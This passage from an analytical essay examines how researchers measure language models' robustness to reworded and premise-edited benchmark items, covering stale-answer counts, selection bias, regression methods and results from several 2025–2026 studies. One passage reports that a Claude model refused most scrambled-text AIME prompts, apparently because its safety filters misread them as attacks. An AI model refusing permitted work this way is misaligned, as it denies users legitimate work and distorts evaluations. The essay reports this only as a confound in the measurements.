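A check in *Compared to What?* shows this. To confirm that their method could detect a strong effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases. For a premise edit, the other 13% would be of more interest, because they include any cases where the model kept an answer that was no longer true.

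A flip can also produce another wrong answer, such as the half-updated 13:00 on the clinic item. Researchers should therefore score answer-changing edits by accuracy against the newly derived answer and count stale answers separately. Flip rate is still useful for paraphrases and answer-preserving edits.

A count of stale answers must also be compared with the number expected by chance. The model in the invented benchmark gets 88 edited items wrong. If these were multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that picked its wrong answers at random would choose the stale one about 29 times. So 60 stale answers would be good evidence that something from the original was interfering, and 30 would be no evidence. On a yes-or-no question every wrong answer is stale, so the count adds no information beyond accuracy. With open answers such as finishing times, an exact match with the stale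 answer is much less likely to be a coincidence. To find the cause of a stale answer, some benchmark builders add a comprehension check, a simple question that tests whether the model has registered the changed premise.

### The trap of keeping only solved items

Many researchers try to test edits only on problems the model can solve, because failing the edited version seems to show little if the model also fails the original. They run the originals once, discard the ones the model gets wrong, and report how many of the rest it still solves after the edit.

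Suppose a model solves every item 80% of the time, whether or not the item has been edited. Of 400 originals, it solves 320 on the first run. It then solves 80% of the edited versions of those 320, which is 256. Accuracy on the selected items appears to fall from 100% to 80%, but the drop comes entirely from the selection. On the 80 discarded families, accuracy would have risen from 0% to 80%.

The size of the false drop depends on how much luck there is in each answer. If the model solves item $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected drop is

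$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

A model that always solves the same 80% of items and never solves the rest has no false drop, while a model whose chances of solving each item are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a false drop of 33 points. Real models can be closer to the second case. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a scientific simulator, GPT-5.1 attempted each of 200 questions four times. It got 42 right every time, 40 wrong every time, and 118 right only some of the time.

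Requiring repeated success makes the problem worse. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports *retention*, the share of initially correct questions that stay correct in every later presentation. If answers vary by chance, a model with an 80% success rate on every question would retain only 33% of them after five more presentations, even if the presentations made no difference. The study compares models on questions that all of them solved at first, which gives them the same starting set but still favours models whose answers vary less.

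Some researchers set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. The model then usually gives the same answer every time, but whether that answer is correct can still depend on chance. The model may always solve an item that it would solve 55% of the time at a higher temperature, and a trivial change in wording can make it always fail. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, and shows that in some cases this triples the variance that rerunning the model can't remove.

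The remedy is to use separate runs for selecting items and for measuring them. In the example, the researcher would select the 320 items on the first run and then run their originals again. The model would solve 80% of them, the same as for the edited versions, so the false drop would disappear. Zhang and colleagues examined the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions on which irrelevant text lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy most. The drop was 20.6 points when they used the same runs to choose the questions and measure the drop, but 12.0 points when they chose the questions with half of the runs and measured the drop with the other half.

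*Phantom Gains* (2026) applies the same principle to mathematics problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for a model. It used eight attempts per problem to select them, then a fresh set of 128 attempts as the baseline for all later comparisons. Some problems turned out to be easier or harder than they had seemed, which made the test less sensitive but couldn't create false changes.

Paraphrase controls also protect against the trap, because the excess drop doesn't use the originals' scores. Among the 320 selected families, the model would solve 80% of the paraphrases and 80% of the edited items, so the excess drop would be zero. But if the researcher kept only families in which the model solved both the original and the paraphrase, the paraphrases would score 100% and the false 20-point drop would reappear.

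### Ceilings, floors and percentages

A model that solves almost none of the original questions can hardly get worse on the variants. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 seemed fairly stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but it had solved only 3.8% of the originals. If a model solves every original, its score can only stay level or fall, and the benchmark builder needs harder families to see any difference.

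The same limits distort comparisons between easy and hard items. In item-by-item comparisons of Llama and Qwen models, *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that items with low initial accuracy mostly improved and items with high initial accuracy mostly got worse. Part of this pattern again comes from selection, since items that first scored high by luck end up in the "easy" group. A researcher who sorts families by original score could easily mistake this for evidence that edits hurt on easy problems and help on hard ones.

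Guessing on the bus question gives 50% accuracy, so a model that starts at 55% can lose only five points by becoming confused. It can fall further only by giving stale answers. If it always repeated the answer it gave to the original question, its accuracy on answer-changing edits would equal its error rate on the originals.

Comparing models with different starting points also requires a choice of scale. Here are two invented models that lose the same number of points between paraphrases and edited items:

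| | Paraphrases | Edited items | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 87% | 78% | 9 | 10% | 47% |
| Model B | 40% | 31% | 9 | 23% | 33% |

The edit causes a larger drop for model B when measured as a share of accuracy, but a larger drop for model A when measured in odds. Li and colleagues used the share of accuracy for their headline figure. Percentage points are the easiest to interpret, while odds are better for comparing models with very different accuracies. Readers can calculate any of these measures if the researcher reports all the accuracies, so there is little excuse for giving only a relative drop.

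### Using the tags in a regression

Subtraction works when each edit has a well-matched paraphrase. Often there isn't one, or the edits differ in several ways at once. The researcher can then estimate a weight for each tag, as in the linear logistic test model, but from one model's answers. This is a *logistic regression* on the odds of a correct answer:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = c_f + b_1\,\text{edited} + b_2\,\text{load} + b_3\,\text{steps} + b_4\,\text{text changed}.$$

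The term $c_f$ is a separate starting level for each family, so the regression compares versions of the same problem. "Edited" is 1 for premise edits and 0 for originals and paraphrases, which also have a load of 0. The coefficient $b_1$ is the effect of any premise edit, however small, and $b_2$ is the additional effect of each dependent conclusion. If a model only has to detect the change, $b_2$ should be about zero. If $b_2$ were −0.2, each extra dependent conclusion would reduce the odds by 18%, and going from a load of 1 to a load of 4 would lower accuracy from 87% to about 79%.

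The tags still have to vary independently. Paraphrases of different lengths help to estimate $b_4$ because they change the text without changing the load. The step count helps only where an edit makes the solution longer or shorter. If all versions in a family take four steps, $c_f$ absorbs any difficulty those steps cause.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used this kind of regression to recheck the results of GSM-Symbolic. That paper had tested 25 models on 100 grade-school problems and 50 variants of each, with different names and numbers. Almost every model did worse on the variants, and the paper concluded that the models didn't really reason. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 25 models, all small open ones from before 2025. When the regression included a separate baseline for each problem, only 8 of the 20 showed a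 statistically significant change.

They also noticed that the variants tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although the creators had said the range didn't increase significantly. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question. Changing 20 minutes to 25 adds only about 0.1 to this sum, while changing it to 200 adds 1. When they included the sum in the regression, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For those four, harder arithmetic may explain much of the drop.

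The other 12 models may still have been affected. Each model's score on the originals comes from only 100 questions, so a real drop of a few points could easily miss the threshold. In several cases, the verdict also depended on whether the regression was fitted once or refitted on 2,000 random resamples of the 100 problems. Długosz and colleagues relied on the resamples.

Comparing variants only within a family also removes the family's starting level. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) covers 399 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly in their original form, each with six rewrites. The model failed at least one rewrite of 93 questions, and for 92 of those it also solved at least one. The analysis compares only the failed and solved rewrites of the same question, which removes the effect of whatever makes a question hard in all its versions. For premise edits,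 the same method would test whether the edits a model fails have higher loads than the edits of the same item that it solves. Families in which the model solves everything or nothing add no information to this comparison, so a strong model may leave few families to analyse.

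## What do comparisons of reworded and edited items find?

Few researchers have tested the same models on originals, paraphrases and both kinds of premise edit. Some reword problems without changing any fact, and others change facts without a matched paraphrase, so readers have to compare the performance drops from rewording and from changing facts using results from different items and models.

### What rewording alone costs

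*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) contains reworded versions of 130 competition problems, half from MATH, a widely used set of such problems, and half from other past contests. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote two versions of every problem, changing the story, the names and the letter for the unknown but keeping the numbers and answer. The researchers then checked the versions by hand.

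They tested 34 models, most of them small open ones and all from 2025 or earlier. On average, accuracy fell by 2.5 points. It fell for 28 models and rose for six. Grouping the models by their score on the originals gives this pattern:

| Accuracy on originals | Models | Average change after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| below 50% | 4 | +2.0 points |
| 50–80% | 16 | −3.5 points |
| 80–90% | 11 | −3.1 points |
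| above 90% | 3 | −1.3 points |

OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a very small model, lost the most, falling from 75.4% to 63.8%. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2 points. But the losses were only loosely related to model strength, since Qwen3-32B lost 4.4 points while the much smaller Qwen3-8B gained 1.8. A score of 80% on 130 problems has a standard error of 3.5 points, and pairing the problems removes only part of that error, so most of the individual drops could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for 28 of the 34 models losing accuracy, although their results aren't independent because they all answered the same problems.

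The models lost an average of 1.5 points on the MATH problems and 3.5 on the other, harder problems. If they had mainly been relying on familiar wording, I would expect a larger loss on MATH, because it is the better-known source.

Some of the loss may come from rewordings that changed the problem. In the example that Kirtane and colleagues use to illustrate their method, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on $4x$ more dogs or if $x$ of Nate's dogs went to Denali, which gives $x = 5$. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same if she acquired $4y$ more first editions or if he gave her $y$ signed copies. But signed copies don't add to her first editions, so the equation becomes

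$$\frac{16+4y}{12} = \frac{16}{12-y},$$

and the answer is 8. The stored answer is still 5. The researchers had picked this style of rewording over three milder ones after a trial on a single problem, apparently this one, in which it gave the strongest models their lowest scores.

Faults that bad can't be common, because GPT-5 gave the stored answer to 504 of the 520 rewordings. At most 16 of them, or 3%, could have lowered its score. Faults in that many items could explain the average loss of 2.5 points, but not the 11.5 points that OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B lost, so rewording does lower the scores of some small models. For the strongest models of 2025, the drop is too small to tell apart from the effects of chance and faulty items.

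Even a trivial change can alter a model's answer. *perturber* lists cases in which a model answered correctly, then wrongly after a doubled space or a typo was introduced. The examples were selected because the answer changed, so they don't show how often this happens.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 much more drastically, in 13 ways. One inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others spell every word backwards, alternate the words of two problems, or write the text into a grid that is read in a zigzag. The prompt explains the rule, and the model has to decode the problem before solving it. Few of these changes are paraphrases, but they give a rough upper limit on how much rewording could lower accuracy.

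| Model | Average drop over the 13 changes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Scrambled text lowers GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 3%, so an ordinary paraphrase probably lowers it by less. Claude's accuracy fell for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. Judged by accuracy alone, Claude would have seemed as fragile as a 7-billion-parameter model.

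Much of the loss in other models comes from decoding the text. Gemini solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems when the zigzag ran along the rows of the grid and 65% when it ran down the columns, though the mathematics was the same. All the models did relatively well on the substitutions, such as "not not", which are closest to paraphrases.

In a separate test, the researchers left the problems unscrambled but asked models to solve several unrelated ones in a single prompt, and scored only the last. Every open model did worse than when it got that problem alone. A fair comparison between originals and variants therefore also requires each prompt to include the same amount of other work.

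### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

In August 2026, Thatikonda and colleagues compared two kinds of premise edit on two sets of logic questions. FOLIO gives a few statements and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. Logical Deduction contains puzzles about the order of objects, such as books on a shelf. Each edit changed one logical element, such as by turning "or" into "and", deleting "not", or swapping "left" and "right". A solver program checked whether the answer had changed.

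They tested seven open models from 2024 and 2025, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from the original items to the edited ones:

| Model | FOLIO, answer kept | FOLIO, answer changed | Puzzles, answer kept | Puzzles, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | −5.59 | −27.33 | −4.00 | +2.87 |
| Gemma3-4B | +2.38 | −29.33 | −2.91 | −0.32 |
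| Gemma3-12B | +5.93 | −16.00 | +3.40 | −7.70 |
| Gemma3-27B | +3.55 | −23.33 | +2.79 | −12.95 |
| Llama3-8B | +5.29 | −21.33 | −4.05 | −8.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.12 | −22.67 | −0.68 | −0.32 |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.47 | −4.67 | +3.13 | −8.23 |

Edits that kept the answer barely changed average scores, which rose 1.6 points on FOLIO and fell 0.3 on the puzzles. Edits that changed the answer lowered average scores by 20.7 points on FOLIO and 5.0 on the puzzles. Both kinds of edit alter a similar amount of text, so small changes in wording can't explain the gap.

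The averages could have stayed stable even if the models mishandled the answer-preserving edits. A model that overlooks such an edit can still answer correctly, and answers that change from wrong to right can offset those that change from right to wrong. In a related test with the same kind of edit, Gemma3-27B's score on FOLIO rose from 81.2% to 82.1%, yet 11 of the 68 edited items switched between right and wrong. Some of these switches may be random, since the test had no second run of the unchanged items to show how often answers switch without an edit. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that took only the answer-preserving test, switched on 8 of the 68 FOLIO items and on 1 of 124 puzzles.

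A model's reasoning can also get worse while its answers stay right. Thatikonda and colleagues had Gemini grade Qwen3-4B's solutions to 24 law-school puzzles before and after three edits that didn't change the correct answer. The share of solutions with valid inferences fell from 75% to 58%, and the share whose final answer followed from the reasoning fell from 88% to 63%. These figures are only suggestive because the sample is small and the grader was another model.

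### Were the models giving the old answer?

The obvious explanation for the gap is that models kept giving the stale answer. The rates on answer-changing edits were substantial:

| Model | Stale answers on FOLIO | Stale answers on puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 36.2% | 24.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 30.4% | 13.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 27.5% | 13.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 42.0% | 16.0% |
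| Qwen3-4B | 15.9% | 3.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.2% | 18.9% |

Thatikonda and colleagues tested whether each stale rate was above 10%. That threshold is low for FOLIO, which has three possible answers, because a model that picks its wrong answers at random will pick the stale one in half of its errors. The seven models got about 51% of the edited FOLIO items wrong on average, so chance alone would produce a stale rate of about 26%. The actual average was 29%, so the old answer seems to have had little or no extra influence on the models' errors.

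The puzzles look different, at least for the better models. Each puzzle has three to seven options, so between a sixth and a half of the wrong answers would be stale by chance. About half of Gemma3-27B's wrong answers were stale, as were more than 60% of Gemma3-12B's. Qwen3-4B made only about eight errors, six of them stale. These models may have recalled the published answer, or they may have read "left" where the text now had "right", which would produce the same answer.

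### Harder answers, or harder edits?

If the old answer had little influence on FOLIO, something else must explain the 20-point loss. One possible cause is a change in the mix of correct answers. An edit that breaks a proof usually doesn't supply a new one, so it often changes the correct answer from "true" to "uncertain". Models may be worse at recognising when the premises neither prove nor disprove a conclusion.

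Suppose a model is right on 90% of items whose answer is "true" or "false" and on 60% of those whose answer is "uncertain". If two-thirds of the originals have a definite answer, it scores 80% on them. If the answer to every edited item is "uncertain", it scores 60% on those. The 20-point drop is close to Gemma3-27B's, even though the model is as good on edited items as on originals with the same answer. The real mix of answers is probably less extreme, but the study doesn't report it. A researcher could check whether the mix explains the drop by comparing each edited item with unedited ones that have the same correct answer.

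The answer-preserving and answer-changing edits also come from different sets of questions, because not every question has a valid edit of each kind. On FOLIO, 68 questions had answer-preserving edits and 50 had answer-changing ones. Thatikonda and colleagues add that reaching a new answer often takes substantially different reasoning, which could lower scores even if the original question has no influence on the model.

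The problem of mixed answers affects the puzzles less. An edit changes which book is on the far left, and there is no reason for the green book to be a harder answer than the red one. I therefore give more weight to Gemma3-27B's 12.95-point loss on the puzzles than to its larger loss on FOLIO.

Qwen3-4B's results support the same conclusion. It solved 95.5% of the original puzzles and 95.2% of the answer-changing versions, so its answers evidently reflected edits such as changing "left" to "right". Yet it lost nearly 23 points on FOLIO. A general tendency to overlook edits would have hurt it on both, so the FOLIO loss more likely comes from harder reasoning or harder answers. Qwen3-4B also followed the edits much better than a model with 27 billion parameters, although it has only 4 billion. One possible reason is that it writes long solutions. It scored 85% on the law-school puzzles when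 allowed 10,000 tokens, but only 37% under a different procedure that capped each solution at 2,000.

Bao and Fu (2025), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, provide an extreme case of the answer-mix problem. Their paper, from December 2025, compares removing a rule with rewriting it in an equivalent form, such as turning "if green, then cold" into "if not cold, then not green". They trained three small models (BERT, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama) on 80 synthetic puzzles with four true-or-false questions each. All three models got the same scores:

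| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 100% |
| Rules rewritten | 100% |
| Redundant rule removed | 100% |
| Necessary rule removed | 25% |
| Contradictory fact added | 0% |

They conclude that language models handle rewording perfectly but can't adjust to missing or conflicting evidence. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to answer "true" to every question. In the printed example, Anne is green or blue, and a chain of rules makes her cold, then rough, then young, then nice. The four questions are about those four properties, and every answer is "true", so a model that always says "true" would score 100% on this puzzle and on every rewrite of it. Without the rule that cold people are rough, only "cold" still follows, and the same model would score 25%. After the contradiction is added, the official answers are all "false", and it would score zero.

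I think the other puzzles are built like this one, because the results for three very different models agree to the percentage point. If so, we can't learn anything about reasoning from the results. This is easy to fix by including original questions whose answer is "false", so that a model can't succeed in training by always giving the same answer.

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (July 2026) has a better-controlled comparison, though with a tiny model. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to carry out its intermediate steps in internal activations instead of in writing. They then made both kinds of edit to the same 345 items. The model was right on 96.8% of the answer-preserving versions and 20.9% of the answer-changing ones, so it was mostly ignoring the premise that determined the answer. Different base items can't explain a gap that large, and neither can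 an especially difficult kind of answer, because each question offers two categories and the answer-changing edit makes the other one correct.

Its ordinary test score didn't reveal this. Over ten rounds of training in which internal steps replaced more of the written ones, accuracy on the originals rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while accuracy on the answer-changing versions fell from 60.7% to 27.9%. A model trained to write out its steps switched to the new answer in 72.5% of the cases where it had solved the original, compared with 16.6% for the best version of the model with internal steps. These figures shouldn't be applied to general-purpose models, because a model trained on a single type of puzzle can easily learn a shortcut.

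### RE-IMAGINE's three levels

Xu and colleagues arranged their variants in a hierarchy inspired by Pearl's "ladder of causation", which ranks questions about correlation, intervention and counterfactuals:

| Level | What the model gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | the published item | an unchanged GSM8K problem |
| Mutate | the item with a change inside it | new numbers, an irrelevant fact |
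| Imagine | the item followed by a statement that revises it | a new value, an extra factor, a new condition |

The main tests covered 14 Phi, Llama and GPT models, ranging from Llama 2 to o1-preview, so the results describe models from 2023 and 2024. Each GSM8K prompt included eight worked examples and a warning that the problem might be a trick question with irrelevant information or new assumptions.

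Most models solved about 95% of the original GSM8K problems. Adding an irrelevant fact lowered the larger models' accuracy only slightly. New numbers lowered nearly every model's accuracy by around ten points, and the appended changes lowered it further, even after a generous allowance for invalid items. To check that the drops weren't due to an unlucky choice of numbers, the researchers made ten sets of variants from the same 150 problems. Accuracy varied considerably from set to set, but each model's average was below its score on the originals. For most of the appended changes, even the highest score across the ten sets was below the original score.

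Changing the numbers seems to lower scores less in later models. Kirtane and colleagues tested 21 small models, most of them from 2025, on the GSM-Symbolic variants. On average, the models scored about 2.4 points lower on the variants than on the GSM8K test set. The comparison isn't paired, because GSM-Symbolic draws on only 100 of the GSM8K test problems, so I trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

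Irrelevant additions did more harm in code. Xu and colleagues asked models to find a condition that stays true each time a program repeats a loop, then added variables that didn't affect the original ones. Smaller models did worse even when the additions had names like "junk_0", and scores fell further when the names resembled those in the original program. When the added code also read the original variables and changed them in ways that cancelled out, all the models did much worse. The original solution was still valid in every case.

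### A 20-point drop on causal questions

The researchers repeated the experiment on CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Appended changes lowered the accuracy of the best model in each family by about 20 points, more than irrelevant information did.

In the example they print, a husband and wife may each set an alarm. The text gives the probability that it rings in each of the four cases, and the probability that the wife sets it depending on what her husband does. The question is whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring, leaving aside his influence on his wife. The solver takes the difference he makes when she doesn't set it and the difference he makes when she does, and weights the two by how often each case occurs when he hasn't set it:

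$$0.26 \times (0.41 - 0.08) + 0.74 \times (0.86 - 0.54) \approx 0.32.$$

The result is positive, so the answer is "yes". The probability that the alarm rings when neither sets it is originally 8%. The appended sentence raises it to 25%, which lowers the result to about 0.28, so the answer is still "yes". Changing the answer would require a probability above 130%, which is impossible.

A model that ignored the appended sentence would get this item right. If many of the edits are like this, stale answers can't be the main cause of the 20-point drop, and the extra sentence must be disrupting answers that would otherwise have been correct. The instructions may have made this worse by telling the models to answer only "yes" or "no", so most of them had to do the weighted sum without written working. On GSM8K they could write out their steps.

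### Three steps harder than seven

Extra arithmetic isn't the main cause of the drops on GSM8K, since the models did worse on three-operation items with an appended change than on seven-operation originals. A model that gets each operation right 99% of the time should solve about 97% of three-operation items and 93% of seven-operation ones, so if length were the main cause, the models would have done better on the three-operation items. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern for each model separately.

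That doesn't mean the models failed to recompute, because one awkward sentence can be harder than several sums. In one problem from their tests, Bill has four days to finish a project and takes six seven-hour naps, and the solver must find how long he spent working. The original answer is 96 − 42 = 54 hours. The edited version adds that the total nap time is "set to 38 hours" instead of being the number of naps times their length, so the answer becomes 58. The arithmetic is easier, but the solver has to realise that the last sentence cancels two facts that are still in the text. A person might wonder whether the problem contains a mistake.

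The hardest items in the hierarchy all have this form, so the "imagine" level tests more than recomputing. In the code experiments, changes inside the program lowered scores even though they hardly affected its length or running time. Moving the change to a note below the program lowered scores further.

### Do examples help?

If models do badly on appended changes because the format is unfamiliar, showing them some examples should help. Xu and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt:

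| Worked examples in the prompt | Extra help with the tested item | Accuracy on edited items |
|---|---|---|
| eight original problems | none | baseline |
| seven edited problems | none | about the same |
| seven originals, each with its edited version | its original question and answer | much higher for most models |

Seven examples of edited problems made little difference, so unfamiliarity with the format is probably not the main difficulty. Only the third prompt produced a large improvement, and it also gave the answer to the original version of the tested item.

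Giving a model the original problem and its answer changes the task. In one such prompt, Campbell answered 35 questions correctly, Kelsey answered eight more than Campbell, and Martin answered three fewer than Kelsey. The prompt states the original answer, Martin's score of 40. In the edited version, Kelsey answered seven more than Campbell instead of eight. A model can work through the whole problem again, or it can notice that one number fell by one and subtract one from the original answer to get 39.

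The improvement could come from this shortcut, from the paired examples, or from the labels that distinguish the original question from the changed one. Most models did better even though the old answer was visible, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an old answer misleads a model simply by being available. It may be more misleading when nothing identifies it as old.

The researchers also paired new numbers with each of the other changes in the same item. For every model, average accuracy was lower than with a single change, and the gap from the originals widened. Both results would occur even if the combined drop in accuracy were just the sum of the drops from each change.

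### The newest models

No published results seem to compare originals, paraphrases and premise edits on the same items for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest results cover only part of this comparison. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on the scrambled AIME problems, which kept the original facts. GPT-5.1 was tested on the GSM-SEM variants, which changed the story but were meant to keep the calculation.

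*The Table Says Otherwise* (June 2026) changes facts in a table but keeps the question and the steps needed to answer it the same. Models could often read a single changed cell correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did slightly better on the changed tables at the easiest level. Stronger models coped better with questions that needed more steps, but they still scored lower on the changed tables than on the originals. In many of the changed answers that the researchers inspected, the model's justification had shifted from the values in the table to real-world knowledge. The lower scores therefore combine any failure to recompute with the effect of a conflict between the table and the model's prior knowledge.

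Running the existing tests on newer models might not fill the gap. Qwen3-4B already solves more than 95% of the original ordering puzzles, so a much stronger model would probably solve nearly all of them, edited or not. Suppose such a model got one version right and the other wrong on 4% of the 157 puzzles with answer-changing edits. The standard error of the drop in accuracy would be about 1.6 points, and the drop would have to be at least 4.5 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a smaller drop would require more puzzles, or puzzles hard enough that the model sometimes fails the originals.

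## Do the drops show remembered solutions or harder problems?

A model that solves a published item and then fails an edited version may have relied on a remembered answer or method. But the edited version may also need a skill the model lacks, in which case it would have failed even if it had never seen the original.

Three test items can help show whether a drop comes from remembered solutions or harder problems. The first is the clinic item with 25-minute appointments, which keeps the original method. The second starts with a 20-minute appointment and makes each later one 10% longer than the last, so the doctor finishes at about 14:02. The third is a newly written problem that has no familiar original but uses the same calculation as the second, such as one about a runner whose laps each take 10% longer than the last.

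| Explanation | 25-minute appointments | Each appointment 10% longer | New problem about laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer | 12:30 | 12:30 | no old answer to repeat |
| Remembered method | 13:15 (correct) | 12:30 | usually correct |
| Missing skill | 13:15 (correct) | assorted wrong times | assorted wrong answers |

Based on the published comparisons, remembered answers are unlikely to be the main cause of the drops for most models from 2024 and 2025. The comparisons are less useful for telling whether a model relied on a remembered method or lacked a skill, because few of them include anything like the last column.

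### New numbers, same method

GSM-Symbolic made this kind of test famous in October 2024. Its results are now of historical interest because the models it tested are obsolete and, as Długosz and colleagues showed, chance and larger numbers in the problems could account for many of the drops.

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues took 115 competition problems from the MATH dataset and made five versions of each with random numbers. They controlled the difficulty of the new numbers by hand to try to avoid making the arithmetic harder. They tested 33 models, the newest from early 2025, and accuracy fell by about ten points on average. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% on the originals to 92.5% on the variants, and o3-mini fell from 97.4% to 92.5%.

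Memory of the originals could produce such a drop, but it probably isn't the main cause. Hong and colleagues did the same with 115 programming exercises from the website LeetCode, which they rewrote as mathematics questions so that models were unlikely to have met them in that form. The average drop was again about ten points. If familiar text had caused the drop on MATH, the drop on the rewritten exercises should have been much smaller. (LeetCode does print sample inputs with their outputs, so some of the answers may have been familiar anyway.)

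One of the printed examples suggests that awkward numbers are another cause. The original problem has a right triangle with legs of 10 and 24, so the hypotenuse is 26. A random version has legs of 16 and 10, so the hypotenuse is $\sqrt{356}$, or about 18.87. The steps are the same, but problem writers choose convenient numbers, and random draws lose them. But Hong and colleagues report no significant increase in calculation errors, so awkward numbers may not explain the whole drop either.

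### Edits that keep the method and edits that break it

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, February 2025) compares *simple edits*, which leave the original solution method working, with *hard edits*, which make that method fail and require more advanced skills. Both kinds change the answer. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard version of each of 279 problems from the highest difficulty level of MATH, changing as little text as possible. A second annotator checked each problem, and the researchers reviewed every case in which o1-mini's answer differed from the stored one.

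They tested 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier:

| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27% | 94.98% | 78.49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47% | 91.04% | 78.14% |
| GPT-4o | 67.03% | 62.01% | 39.43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52% | 58.42% | 38.71% |
| Average of 18 | 54.0% | 51.5% | 34.1% |

A model that only repeated the original answers would score close to zero on the simple edits. o1-mini solved 265 of them, compared with 263 of the originals, and none of its 14 wrong answers matched the original answer. Across all 18 models, the original answer made up about 5% of the wrong answers on simple edits and 6% on hard ones. o1-mini solved 44 fewer problems on the hard edits than on the originals, and nine of its 60 wrong answers there were the original answer. Even if memory caused all nine, they would explain only about a fifth of the drop.

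The simple edits did expose one model. MATH has an official training part and a test part, and Huang and colleagues took problems from both. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, gave these results:

| Source of the problem | Originals solved | Simple edits solved |
|---|---|---|
| Training part (164 problems) | 53 | 12 |
| Test part (115 problems) | 6 | 9 |

MetaMath had presumably learned many of the training problems word for word, yet only 13 of its 258 wrong answers on simple edits matched the original answer. Memory can therefore raise a model's score on the originals without producing many stale answers on the variants, perhaps because even a small change in the text stops the model from recalling the solution. So a stale-answer rate close to chance, like the one Thatikonda and colleagues found on FOLIO, can't rule out memorisation.

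The other 17 models lost an average of 3.0 points on simple edits of training problems and 0.3 on those of test problems. This small difference is probably also due to memory.

### Harder by design

The drop on hard edits averages about 20 points, but it can't be attributed to memory in the same way. The annotators were told to make these problems harder. They raised the degree of polynomials, replaced small numbers with ones large enough to rule out trying every case, and removed symmetries that had made the originals easy, so a student who had never seen the originals would also do worse on the hard versions.

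The training and test parts of MATH offer a partial check. If models failed hard edits because they remembered the solutions to particular training problems, they should lose more on edits of those problems than on edits of test problems. Models lost an average of 21 points on the training problems and 18 on the test problems, but the nine large commercial models lost slightly more on the test problems (21 points against 19). Memory of particular training problems therefore explains little of the drop. A remembered *method* could still explain much of it, because both parts of MATH use the same methods, and the test problems had been online for years.

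A better control would be a set of new problems that are as hard as the edited ones but don't resemble any published problem. Beyer and Reed use a related design for grid puzzles in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*. They disguise the vocabulary of two famous puzzles to test the effect of familiar wording, and separately vary the size and difficulty of new puzzles.

The unedited problems have since become too easy for the best models. Gemini 3 Pro solved 96.4% of a set of 500 MATH problems, according to Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), and the company no longer runs the test on new models. But a high score on the originals doesn't show how well a model handles hard edits, since o1-mini solved 94% of its originals and still scored 16 points lower on the hard edits.

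### What the wrong solutions look like

Reading a model's solutions can help distinguish remembered solutions from harder problems when accuracy alone can't. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorisation.

In one of their examples, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random. The original problem is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups, ten are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the problem is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then sit between the other two, which happens in a third of the cases where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude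 correctly noted that all three must sit together, but left out the middle-seat condition and answered 1/12. It was right in ten of 20 attempts, and about three of the ten errors were of this kind.

This could be a remembered solution, but someone who had never seen the original might make the same slip. Another example is harder to explain without memory. The original asks for all integers $n$ that satisfy

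$$\lfloor n^2/4 \rfloor - \lfloor n/2 \rfloor^2 = 2,$$

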